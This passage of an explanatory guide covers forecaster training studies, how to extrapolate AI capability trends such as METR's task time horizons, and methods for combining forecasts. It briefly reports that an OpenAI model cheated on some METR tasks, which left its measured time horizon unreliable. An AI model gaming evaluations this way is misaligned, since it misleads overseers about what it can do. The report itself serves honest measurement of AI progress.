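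A combined score from tests of numeracy, cognitive reflection and visual patterns predicted accuracy in all four years, while measures of motivation did not predict it consistently. Training helped high and low scorers about equally, except that scenario training helped high scorers slightly less in Year 1. An organizer can therefore add the gains from training to the gains from testing applicants, and has little reason to reserve the course for the highest scorers.

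### Dropouts and newcomers

Chang and colleagues analyzed only people who had answered more than 30 questions in a year. They argue that anyone below this threshold probably didn't take the task seriously, and the project neither paid such people nor invited them back. But the project randomly assigned people to groups before anyone knew who would pass the threshold. If a dull course made careless forecasters quit, the trained group would look more accurate even if nobody had learned anything.

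In Year 4, 102 trained and 131 untrained people passed the threshold. Suppose the groups started out equal in size and the course caused an extra 22% of the trained group to drop out. If the correlation between staying and accuracy were 0.3, this dropout alone would produce a standardized gap of roughly 0.03, a substantial share of the 0.07 found in the experiment. However, 0.3 is probably too high, since Atanasov and Himmelstein found that people in the project who attempted more questions were slightly less accurate. Dropout also can't easily explain the result in Year 2, when the trained group was larger and had its biggest lead.

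In Year 3, the S in CHAMPS KNOW was advice to choose subjects where forecasters had an advantage over others. Choosing this way can raise a standardized score without improving any individual forecast, so an organizer who needs the whole panel to answer every question would not get this benefit. The advice can't be the main explanation for the results, because the courses in Years 1 and 2 didn't include it and had larger effects.

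Newcomers are the people an organizer is most likely to train, but the evidence that training helps them is weaker from Year 2 onwards. Their scores improved by 10%, 3% and 7% in Years 2, 3 and 4, and none of these gains was statistically significant alone. Pooling the three years gives a standardized gap of about 0.07 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.12), so newcomers probably benefited. Trained veterans had bigger gains in Years 2 and 3 (13% and 9%), but they had chosen to return and may have been the people who found the course most useful.

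Newcomers have no track record, so an organizer can't immediately check whether a course has helped them, but their written explanations may offer an early sign. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, had a language model score explanations from the project for 60 patterns, such as using past data or oversimplifying a complex situation. The combined score correlated at 0.51 with a forecaster's accuracy over a season but at only 0.19 with the accuracy of a single forecast, so an organizer would need several explanations from each person. The score was better at identifying weak forecasters than the very best ones. A higher score after a course would show that people explain their forecasts differently, but the organizer would still have to wait for questions to resolve to know whether the forecasts were better.

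### Which errors training reduces

Training could improve a Brier score by making people better calibrated, better at telling likely events from unlikely ones, or both. The most detailed work is on calibration. Karimi Motahhar and Gruca (2025), in *How does training improve individual forecasts?*, studied 39,481 first forecasts by 851 people over two years of the project, and distinguished two kinds of bias. With compensatory bias, a forecaster errs in opposite directions at the two ends of the probability scale. An overconfident person, for example, overestimates the probability of likely events and underestimates that of unlikely ones. With non-compensatory bias, the probabilities are too high across the whole scale or too low across the whole scale.

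An earlier poster, Karimi Motahhar and Gruca (2021), in *How does training reduce miscalibration?*, explains a model of this kind. It relates the stated probability f to the true probability p as

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁ × log(f ÷ (1 − f)).

A perfectly calibrated forecaster has b₀ = 0 and b₁ = 1. If b₁ is below 1, the forecasts are too extreme. If b₀ is negative, they are too high throughout. In the model, training can change both numbers. The table uses illustrative values to show the effect of each bias in practice.

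| Stated probability | True probability if forecasts are too extreme (b₁ = 0.5) | True probability if forecasts are too high (b₀ = −1) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 4% |
| 50% | 50% | 27% |
| 90% | 75% | 77% |

Training reduced compensatory bias in both years, but non-compensatory bias only in the second. The analysis covers only each person's first forecast on a question, so the improvement can't come from more frequent updating.

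A forecaster who underestimates the pace of AI progress will give probabilities that are too low on nearly every question of the form "Will an AI system do this by December?" This is a non-compensatory bias, the kind that training reduced less reliably. Learning to be less extreme would help by raising this person's 5% forecasts, but it would also lower their 80% forecasts.

### Whether the benefit survives a different score

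The most serious challenge comes from Schuler and colleagues, whose time-weighted Brier score gives later days more weight. They argue that questions usually get easier as more information arrives, which is also true of most AI milestones, and that the ordinary Brier score therefore rewards people for starting late. If trained people started later than untrained ones, they would score better even if they were no more skilled.

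Their remedy is to count each missing day as a 50% forecast. Whether a score should penalize missing days depends on its purpose. A government agency that wants a current forecast every day loses information when a panelist waits. If an organizer asks everyone for a forecast in the same week, nobody can gain by waiting, so the objection hardly applies.

Training and ordinary teams had small benefits under the ordinary Brier score, but no detectable effect under any score that filled in missing days. One of those scores weights all days equally, so the result doesn't depend on the debatable idea that late errors are worse than early ones.

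The estimates come from regressions in which negative weights mean better scores. Superforecaster teams had a weight of −0.56 under the ordinary Brier score and −0.85 under the linear time-weighted one. Every other significant variable except the size of people's updates, including training, had a weight between −0.06 and 0.05. The supposed benefit of training was therefore already small, and the sample of 9,694 people included many who would have failed the 30-question threshold.

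Schuler and colleagues suggest that training and team meetings take up time and so delay people's first forecasts. Training would have to cause a surprisingly long delay to cancel out its benefit. In Year 4, the trained group scored 0.35 and the untrained group 0.38. Suppose each missing day counts as 0.50, the score for a 50% forecast on the 0-to-2 scale. If the untrained group forecast from the first day, the trained group would lose its lead only by missing 20% of the days, or about 22 of the 112 days the average question was open. If the untrained group missed 30% of the days, the trained group would still have to miss about 16 more days than that. The course takes under an hour, so it can't use up that much time itself, although people might put it off, or follow its advice to look for more information before answering.

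Missing days may also have diluted the effect. If both groups joined halfway through a question, they would get the same score for the first half, which would halve the benefit of training. The remaining effect would be hard to detect because Schuler and colleagues tested 29 variables and, to guard against false positives, used 99.92% confidence intervals, which are about 1.7 times as wide as 95% intervals. An effect that fails such a strict test could still be real, but it would be smaller than the original figures of 6 to 12%.

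Researchers could settle much of this with the project's public data. They could check whether trained people started later, and compare trained and untrained people's standing forecasts on the same question on the same day. They could also report the effect of training under each scoring rule with ordinary confidence intervals. If trained people were more accurate on the same days, the course taught them something, and any loss under the time-weighted score would come from starting late, which reminders might fix.

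How long the benefit lasts is less clear. Chang and colleagues found that the trained group was more accurate at both the beginning and the end of each tournament, so the benefit of one session may last about nine months. Their results reveal little about longer periods, because the project changed the course from year to year and returning forecasters stayed in the trained group. A trial that followed people for two years without a refresher would give a better answer.

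### Calibration practice

Calibration training has a narrower aim than CHAMPS KNOW. People answer many questions, state how confident they are, and then see how often they were right at each level of confidence. The questions usually cover general knowledge because the answers are available immediately.

The potential gains from training depend on how overconfident people are at the start. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) reports a survey of nearly 2,000 national security officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partners. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true only 57% of the time. Two minutes of training significantly reduced their overconfidence. The training consisted of showing them data on patterns of overconfidence, according to Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025).

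Experienced forecasters have less to gain from such a warning. Friedman notes that when forecasters in the Good Judgment Project said 95%, the event happened about 85% of the time. On the 0-to-1 Brier scale, miscalibration worsens the score on those forecasts by about (0.95 − 0.85)² = 0.01, compared with (0.90 − 0.57)² = 0.11 for the officials' 90% answers. The warning is still worth giving because it takes only two minutes, but an organizer shouldn't expect practiced forecasters to improve as much as the officials did.

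Feedback alone may not improve people's calibration. *Calibration Feedback With the Practical Scoring Rule Does Not Improve Calibration* (Martin and Mandel, 2025) reports two experiments, with 610 and 871 people, in which participants chose which of two urban areas had more people and said how confident they were. One group learned after every question whether they were right. Another also received a score for each answer and regular reports on whether they were over- or underconfident. Neither group became better calibrated.

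#### Lower confidence or better judgment?

Calibration training may only teach people to be less confident, even when it appears to work. Kelly and Mandel (2024), in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*, tested 70 Canadian analysts before and after a three-to-four-hour commercial online course. The course, from Hubbard Decision Research, includes repeated tests and feedback.

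One technique is the equivalent bet. Suppose a forecaster is 90% confident that a company will release a model by June. They imagine choosing between winning $1,000 if it does and spinning a wheel that has a 90% chance of paying out $1,000. If they would rather spin the wheel, their real confidence is below 90%, and they lower the number until they no longer prefer either bet. The other is a premortem, in which people assume their answer is wrong, explain why it might be, and adjust it.

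The analysts took two kinds of test about the populations of urban areas. In one, they gave ranges that should have contained the true figure 90% of the time. Their ranges were much too narrow before the course and clearly better after it. In the other, they judged statements true or false and gave their confidence. They were already underconfident on this test, and the course made them more so. Averaged over both tests, their bias fell from 21 percentage points of overconfidence to 1. The final figure is close to zero only because overconfidence on the ranges offset underconfidence on the true-or-false statements.

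People who improved on one test were no more likely to improve on the other. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly lowered confidence and did not make analysts better at judging when they were likely to be right. The study had no control group, but practice alone seems unlikely to have made one kind of answer worse. An organizer can avoid lowering confidence that isn't too high by first giving panelists both kinds of test, then teaching caution only where they are overconfident.

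#### From trivia to forecasts

Practice on trivia can improve AI forecasts only if the skill carries over to questions about the future. The most encouraging evidence that it does comes from *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023), in which 153 business students made 52 forecasts about American college football over 11 weeks. After less than 30 minutes with the more challenging version of a general calibration app, students were modestly less overconfident, better calibrated and more accurate than similar students in the comparison group. The researchers call this a proof of concept, because the effect was small and nobody had previously reported such a result.

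Friedman found that officials were similarly overconfident about current facts and future events, so a trivia test can probably reveal a bias that will also affect someone's forecasts. Practicing on trivia may not remove that bias, however. In Kelly and Mandel's study, improvement didn't carry over even between two kinds of question about the same subject.

Lower confidence would help only some AI forecasts. A less confident forecaster might give a wider range for December's task time horizon, which is useful when surprises are common. But if the median is much too low, widening the range equally on both sides doesn't correct it. That requires a better view of how fast AI is advancing, which trivia practice doesn't teach.

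### Training on AI questions

No published controlled trial has randomly assigned people to training and then scored them on AI questions. The closest work compares groups chosen for different reasons. In Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, superforecasters and biosecurity experts forecast the results of a randomized trial on whether language models help people with laboratory work. The superforecasters were more accurate. But most superforecasters were given that title because of their past results, so their success can't show what an hour of training would do for anyone else.

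Some CHAMPS KNOW lessons seem likely to apply to AI, since looking for similar past cases and revising forecasts are useful in any field. But finding the right comparison may be harder when the technology changes quickly. The KNOW part would need rewriting to cover AI companies and their release decisions, and even in geopolitics none of its four principles was clearly linked to better accuracy.

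Organizers can train a panel with existing courses or practice tools. Good Judgment Inc. sells a course called Superforecasting Fundamentals, and Hubbard Decision Research sells the calibration course that the Canadian analysts took. *Quantified Intuitions* describes a website, run by an organization called Sage, that offers calibration quizzes and "pastcasting", in which people forecast events that have already happened. Pastcasting gives feedback within minutes, but it would be difficult to use with people who follow AI closely, because they would remember which company released what and when.

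RAND's forecasting program gave participants seminars, videos and mentors. In RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices*, two of the program's most successful trainees describe what they learned. A mentor advised one of them, Joseph Matveyenko, to start with the base rate and update from there. He also learned to move only about a third of the way towards a new estimate at first, to avoid overreacting to news. He found the training useful for understanding the scoring, but said it concentrated on yes-no questions and left many people unsure how to handle questions with five possible answers. That gap would matter for a panel forecasting which of several companies will lead an AI benchmark.

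The other trainee, Chris Adams, said he sometimes held the right view but gave it too little weight, which hurt his Brier score. A calibration course that mostly lowers confidence might have made this worse. Both men were pleased with the training, but RAND interviewed them because they had done well, so we can't tell from their opinions whether the training improved anyone's accuracy.

An organizer with a large pool of applicants could run a proper trial of training at little extra cost. In the selection plan described earlier, about 225 candidates answer 45 questions, 15 of them about AI. A randomly chosen half could take a one-hour course first. The organizer would then have to choose the best candidates from each half separately, so that nobody loses a place for missing the course.

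With about 112 people in each half, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.37 standard deviations. That is enough to detect a benefit as large as the Good Judgment Project's in Year 2, but probably not one as small as in Year 4, which would take roughly 175 to 200 people in each half. Organizers would learn little from the 15 AI questions alone, because one model release could decide most of them. If they repeated the trial with each new group of applicants and counted everyone they had assigned to either half, they would gradually learn whether training also helps with AI questions.

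## Base rates and trends in AI questions

A trained forecaster answers an AI question by choosing a comparison class of similar past cases, fitting a trend to it, adjusting for known events, and widening the range to allow for mistakes in these steps. For many AI questions, the past cases are earlier values of the quantity being forecast, which has been growing quickly.

A LEAP question from April 2026 is a good test case because part of the answer was known soon afterward. METR's longest 80% task time horizon was 1.5 hours on April 20, and the superforecasters' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.5 hours.

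### Choosing a comparison class

The closest comparison is METR's own earlier paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which found that the 50% task time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly faster since 2024. For a broader comparison, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) covers other kinds of work. It found no field where growth was clearly slower than exponential, but the time horizon for self-driving doubled only about 0.6 times a year, or once every 20 months.

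METR's own results are the better guide to LEAP's question, because it resolves on the same kind of software task. The broader comparison helps with abilities that nobody has measured for long. Someone forecasting household robots, for example, might reasonably give the self-driving figure more weight than the software one.

Forecasters can also use base rates to predict when results will be published. METR added new models to its chart on nine dates between August 6, 2025 and April 20, 2026, never more than eight weeks apart. Based on that record, a forecaster would have expected several more results by December.

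### Why "expect little change" fails

In geopolitics, a good first guess is often that things will stay as they are. For example, most leaders keep their jobs from one month to the next. When a quantity is growing, a forecaster has to decide what to hold constant, such as its level or its growth rate.

GPT-5 set a record in August 2025 with an 80% task time horizon of 25 minutes, according to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*. Over the next 257 days the record rose to 90 minutes, although METR changed its set of tasks in between. LEAP's question covered almost the same length of time, 255 days. A forecaster could therefore expect:

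- no change, which gives 1.5 hours;
- another 65 minutes, which gives 2.6 hours;
- another multiplication by 3.6, which gives 5.4 hours.

If a quantity has been growing exponentially, the last of these assumptions is the cautious one, because it keeps the growth rate the same. The other two imply a sharp slowdown.

The standard tool is the doubling time:

doubling time = days elapsed ÷ log₂(new value ÷ old value)

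future value = current value × 2^(days ahead ÷ doubling time)

An increase from 25 to 90 minutes in 257 days is a doubling time of 139 days, or about four and a half months. The superforecasters' median of 3.5 hours implies a doubling time of 255 ÷ log₂(3.5 ÷ 1.5) = 209 days, or about seven months.

The same formula turns a yes-no question into a question about how fast the record doubles. To pass 6 hours by December 31, the record had to double twice in 255 days, so the probability of "yes" is the probability that the doubling time is about 128 days or less.

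Some of LEAP's longer-range forecasts look odd when converted this way. Going from a 1.5-hour horizon to an eight-hour one takes 2.4 doublings, which would be complete in September 2027 even at the seven-month pace. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median dates of 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from experts and 2037 from the public. If the experts meant the end of 2030, they expected a doubling time of almost two years. Some may have had a specific reason to expect a slowdown, or doubted that METR could measure such long tasks, but anyone who assumed that the horizon grows by a fixed number of hours rather than by doubling would also have forecast too late a date.

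### Scores that stop at 100%

A benchmark score of 60% can't double. Forecasters can instead convert a score s, written as a fraction, to log-odds, extend a straight line, and convert the result L back:

L = ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) and s = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−L)

For example, the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for the share of research tasks that its coding agents completed on their own in March and in the autumn. The last two columns extend each trend by another period of the same length.

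| Human time needed | March | Autumn | Next, straight line | Next, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 69% | 71% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 57% | 66% |

The two rows rose by about the same amount in percentage points, but the longer tasks improved more in log-odds (1.28 against 1.05). The method predicts bigger gains for the longer tasks as they pass through the middle of the scale. It predicts smaller gains near the top, whereas a straight line would eventually pass 100%. OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents, so better models may not be the only cause of the trend.

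Log-odds and doubling times are closely related. In a model that METR has tried, and that Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, use as their baseline, the log-odds that an AI system completes a task taking a human t minutes are

α − β × log₂(t),

where α is the system's ability and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each doubling of the 50% task time horizon then adds β to the log-odds on every task. If time horizons double at a steady pace, the log-odds on any one task therefore rise in a straight line. For a whole benchmark this is only approximate, since a few very hard problems can hold out long after the rest.

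Faulty problems lower the highest score a system can get on a benchmark. If that maximum is a share c, the forecaster should convert a score s to log-odds with ln(s ÷ (c − s)), then multiply by c after converting the forecast back to a share. On the original FrontierMath Tier 4, c may have been as low as 62%. If so, GPT-5.4 Pro's score of 38% was 61% of the valid problems. If its successors gained 1 in log-odds, the ordinary formula would predict a score of 62%, whereas the corrected one would predict 50% on the faulty version and 81% once Epoch AI has repaired it.

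Log-odds can't help once a benchmark is saturated. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody can extrapolate scores on the tests that will challenge future systems, because those tests don't exist yet. METR's measure is therefore appealing in large part because it covers models from several years on one scale.

### The METR forecast, step by step

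#### Which period to fit

A forecaster who extrapolated from the results of two leading models in late 2025 could have been badly wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 had an 80% task time horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The increase from GPT-5's 25 minutes in August to that result in December implies a doubling time of more than three years, while the increase from 27 minutes in December to 90 the following April implies one of 70 days. Trends over such short periods mostly reflect noise and the differences between particular models.

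A trend estimated over a long period can miss a real change of pace. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January 2026 update, estimates that 50% task time horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have grown about tenfold a year since (a doubling time of 3.6 months). It attributes the faster pace to companies using a larger share of their computing power for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). It forecasts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once that share is large.

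Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed 228 METR tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes therefore requires much less progress than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The 80% record had only recently passed 30 minutes, so its earlier growth may overstate how fast it could grow from 1.5 hours.

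The table shows what different doubling times imply for the end of 2026, starting either from the record in April or from the 3 hours 6 minutes that METR published on May 8.

| Doubling time | From 1.5 hours on April 20 | From 3.1 hours on May 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months (since 2019) | 3.4 hours | 6.7 hours |
| 131 days (METR's estimate since 2023) | 5.8 hours | 10.9 hours |
| Four months | 6.4 hours | 12.0 hours |

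The superforecasters' median forecast was close to the slowest of these paces. A forecaster who gave the four-month pace a weight of two thirds and the seven-month pace a weight of one third would have expected 1.8 doublings, which would bring the figure to 5.2 hours.

#### When models come out

Records rise in jumps, as new models come out. The 1.5-hour record belongs to a model released before the survey, and AI developers had kept working since then. Counting from April 20 leaves out that progress, but the record on December 31 will also belong to a model that is some weeks old, so the correction depends on the difference between the two models' ages. If the first model was two months old and the second will be one month old, there are 285 days of progress rather than 255, and the forecast rises from 5.2 to 6 hours.

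Forecasters should also check which models are already out but not yet measured. METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, often takes longer to publish, and skips some models. Forecasters could have looked for Claude Mythos Preview, for example. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, written just after the May 8 result, mentions a chart from about a month earlier that showed Mythos's performance on a broader index of AI capabilities. So some evidence of its strength was public around when the survey opened.

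#### How wide a range to give

The forecast range for a quantity that grows by doubling should be symmetrical in doublings rather than hours. Assuming a four-month or a seven-month pace shifts the December figure by about half a doubling either way, and measurement noise and release dates could each plausibly shift it as much. It is therefore reasonable to place the 10th and 90th percentiles one doubling either side of the median, which gives a forecast of 3, 6 and 12 hours. This forecast puts the chance of finishing at or below 3.5 hours at about one in six, whereas the median superforecaster put it at one in two.

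#### What May 8 should have changed

The result for Mythos doubled the record to 3.1 hours 18 days after the survey opened. Anyone who still expected 3.5 hours was then predicting a rise of only 13% over the remaining 237 days. The final figure could be lower than 3.1 hours only if METR revised its measurements, so forecasters should have moved nearly all of their probability above that level.

Deciding how far to raise the median is harder. The four-month trend line from April still gives 6.4 hours, because it doesn't depend on when the jumps happen. Restarting the trend from the new record gives 12 hours. But a new record tends to be above the trend, partly because the model is new and partly because the highest of several noisy measurements is often high by luck. A compromise halfway between the two estimates, measured in doublings, is about 9 hours.

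One jump was also weak evidence that progress had sped up. Lee (2026) had noted a month earlier, in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, that METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was too wide to show whether the recent acceleration was real or a statistical artifact.

In June, METR could not give a reliable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model had cheated on some tasks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports estimates of about 11 hours if those attempts count as failures, 71 if METR leaves them out, and more than 270 if they count as successes. In October, Nguyen and Fithian described Mythos as the last model on the chart. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, adding much longer and more open-ended tasks.

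The latest value for Mythos's 80% task time horizon is somewhat higher than the original. Naam's November critique, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives the horizon as 4 hours, already above the superforecasters' median forecast for the end of the year.

METR published no new figure between May and November. A forecaster who relied on its publication record would have given such a long gap almost no chance, although METR had warned on May 8 that it was running out of long tasks. A forecast of the published figure therefore needs to include some probability that it won't change. After May 8, a forecaster might have given a 20% chance that the figure would end the year at about 3.1 hours, and spread the rest over higher values.

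### Composite indexes

A composite index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) depends less on any one set of tasks. ECI jointly estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability from the models' benchmark scores. The index can add new benchmarks as old ones saturate. But, as Nguyen and Fithian note, its points don't correspond to anything outside the index, whereas an hour of human work is easy to understand.

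ECI rises by a roughly constant number of points a year, so a forecaster can extend it with a straight line. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports a pace of 14 points a year since late 2024 by Epoch AI's estimate, and 16.4 since August 2025 by OpenAI's internal version. Naam cites a rule of thumb that about five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% task time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would have doubled every 4.3 months, and the record would have risen from 1.5 to 5.8 hours over the 255 days. This supports the faster rows of the table but isn't independent evidence, because the rule comes from the models METR measured.

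An index can also show whether progress is speeding up across many tests. Anthropic has its own version, and METR found that it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds two cautions from METR, that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

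That estimate also includes models Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that the public models alone could be read as a single jump at Mythos with no change of pace. Forecasters predicting a public leaderboard should therefore be careful about using the faster rate, since internal progress affects the leaderboard only when a company releases the model.

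A high score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) doesn't guarantee good work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. The two with the highest ECI scores still fell short of the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### The case against extrapolation

Naam argues that these trends badly overstate what AI can do at work. He estimates that AI systems complete tasks of about 16 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google with 80% reliability. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. ECI-based estimates of METR's measure are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some gap was expected because METR times people who are new to a task. A specialist who knows the project might be up to ten times faster, but that would still leave a factor of three or four. Naam also finds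 that OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly than the METR trend from June to October.

The tasks themselves are one likely reason. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, stresses that a program can score all of them, that none involves working with others, and that few penalize mistakes. METR's November update included tasks that require more judgment, and models did worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful.

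Other critics doubt the measurements. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the one-to-four-hour range, where the leading models of 2025 were improving. A company that trained its models on similar tasks could raise their results on the chart a lot without improving them much elsewhere.

The level of a time horizon is much less certain than its growth. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with uncertain human completion times. A systematic error in those times could make every time horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. An error that affects all models equally cancels out when a forecaster extends the trend. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains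 untested.

METR also considered fitting a curve that levels off, but decided against it because the data show no slowdown yet. Without one, small differences in the early results would lead to very different estimates of where the curve levels off.

This reply is enough for LEAP's question, which METR's measurements will settle whether or not the tasks resemble real work. For a question about how much research AI will do inside companies, a forecaster should instead start from records of real use, such as OpenAI's, even though they cover less than a year.

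A trend can also end for reasons that past data don't show. *METR Time Horizons* predicted a slowdown because companies could shift only so much more computing power to reinforcement learning. A forecaster who found that argument convincing should have lowered the median forecast as well as widened the range. So far, the evidence from Anthropic suggests no such slowdown. Infobae reports that METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress there over the next 12 months, though METR had little confidence in this conclusion and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the review.

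## Combining forecasts from several people

Forecasters who extend METR's trend can still reach different answers because they fit the trend to different periods or expect different release dates. An organizer with a panel of 40 forecasters usually has to report a single answer. Aggregation means combining several people's forecasts into one. Tetlock and colleagues credited aggregation more than recruitment, training or teamwork for the Good Judgment Project's accuracy.

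### Means, medians and odds

Suppose three people give probabilities of 10%, 20% and 50% that a company will release a certain model by June. An organizer could combine them using:

- **The mean.** Add up the forecasts and divide by the number of people: (10% + 20% + 50%) ÷ 3 = 26.7%.
- **The median.** Take the middle forecast, 20%.
- **The geometric mean of odds.** The odds for a probability p are p ÷ (1 − p). Multiply the n people's odds together, take the nth root, and convert the result o back with o ÷ (1 + o). Here the odds are 0.11, 0.25 and 1, the cube root of their product is 0.303, and the combined forecast is 23.2%. Averaging the log-odds gives the same answer.
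- **A weighted mean.** Multiply each forecast by a weight, add up the results and divide by the sum of the weights. If the person who said 50% has the best record and gets a weight of 4, while the others get 1, the answer is 38.3%.
- **Extremizing.** Raise the pooled odds to a power a greater than 1, which moves the forecast away from 50%. With a = 2, the odds of 0.303 become 0.092, or 8.4%.

The table gives each method's Brier score on the 0-to-1 scale.

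| Method | Combined forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 26.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Median | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 23.2% | 0.59 | 0.05 |
| Weighted mean | 38.3% | 0.38 | 0.15 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized | 8.4% | 0.84 | 0.01 |

Extremizing improves the score slightly if the event doesn't happen and worsens it a lot if it does. It improves the expected score only if the true probability is below 15.8%, the midpoint of 8.4% and 23.2%.

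The methods also react differently to extreme answers. If the person at 10% had said 0.1% instead, the median would stay at 20% and the mean would fall only to 23.4%, but the geometric mean of odds would drop to 5.9%. That drop is reasonable if the person has strong evidence, but the median is safer if they were careless. Taking the median also helped in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. A single forecast of 0% would pull the geometric mean to 0% whatever everyone else said, so an organizer who uses this method should set a minimum forecast, such as 1%.

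The organizer must also choose how to combine quantile forecasts. Suppose one forecaster's 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for METR's December figure are 2, 4 and 8 hours, and another's are 6, 12 and 24. Taking the geometric mean of each pair of percentiles gives 3.5, 6.9 and 13.9 hours. The organizer could instead average the probabilities that the two people give to each possible value, which gives 2.5, 6.9 and 19 hours if both forecasts are bell curves on a logarithmic scale.

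The median is the same, but the second range is wider because it allows for either forecaster being right. The wider range is the better choice if the forecasters disagree about a substantive question, such as whether the recent fast pace will last. Combining the percentiles is better if their differences are mostly random error.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

The mean can't score worse than its members do on average. On the 0-to-1 Brier scale,

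score of the mean = average score of the members − variance of their forecasts.

If the event happens, the three people in the example score 0.81, 0.64 and 0.25, an average of 0.567. The mean of their forecasts scores 0.538, which is better by 0.029, the variance of the forecasts. The improvement is the same if the event doesn't happen, because it depends only on how much the forecasts differ.

Averaging helps most when people err in different directions. If the true probability is 25%, the three forecasts of 10%, 20% and 50% are off by −15, −5 and +25 points, and their mean is off by less than 2. But suppose the true probability is 60%, and all three forecasters went too low because they assumed a long doubling time. Their errors are then −50, −40 and −10 points, and the mean is 33 points too low. Extremizing, which moves the mean further from 50%, increases the error to almost 52 points.

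More people don't solve this problem. If each person's error has a standard deviation of s, and any two people's errors have a correlation of r, the average of n forecasts has an error with variance

s² × (r + (1 − r) ÷ n).

If each forecaster's typical error is 15 points and the errors are independent, averaging 30 people's forecasts reduces the typical error to 2.7 points. With a correlation of 0.5 between forecasters' errors, it is still 10.8 points, and adding more people cannot reduce it below 10.6.

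In the April 2026 survey on METR's 80% task time horizon, combining the groups' forecasts also could not have corrected the error they shared. The median forecasts of experts, superforecasters and the public were all between 3 and 3.5 hours, so any average of them is too, but the latest estimate for Claude Mythos Preview is already higher.

### When to extremize

Extremizing makes sense when each forecaster has only part of the evidence. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) illustrates this with a coin whose chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0% to 100%. Two experts each see one flip come up heads, so each gives the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads. The combined forecast should also be 2/3 if they saw the same flip, but if they saw different flips, it should be 3/4, which is what someone who knew about both would say.

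Any average of the two forecasts is still 2/3. To reach 3/4, the organizer has to increase the odds from 2 to 3, which means raising them to a power of about 1.6. When n people start from 50%, the right exponent is 1 if they all see the same evidence and n if each sees separate evidence with independent errors. With an exponent of 3, the three forecasts in the earlier example would combine to 2.7%.

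*Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) gives a further reason to extremize. Random error tends to push people's stated probabilities toward the middle of the scale, because someone whose real belief is, say, 2% has much more room to err upward than downward.

Moving the forecast away from 50% isn't always right, however. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) uses the example of a place where it rains on 20% of days. If forecasters give tomorrow an average chance of 30%, their evidence points toward rain, so the combined forecast should go up. To extremize away from a base rate with odds of o_b, the organizer uses

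new odds = o_b × (pooled odds ÷ o_b)^a.

With an exponent of 2, the forecasts of 10%, 20% and 50% combine to 26.8% when the starting point is a 20% base rate, and to 8.4% when it is 50%. The starting point matters more here than the choice between a mean and a median.

In the model used by *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), pushing a forecast slightly toward the extremes is more likely to improve it than to make it worse. The exponents that worked best in the Good Judgment Project's earlier data were fairly small. Atanasov and colleagues used 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for elite ones, while Dana and colleagues used 2 for people who worked separately. The lower exponents for teams fit the theory that forecasts need less extremizing when people share evidence, as teammates do.

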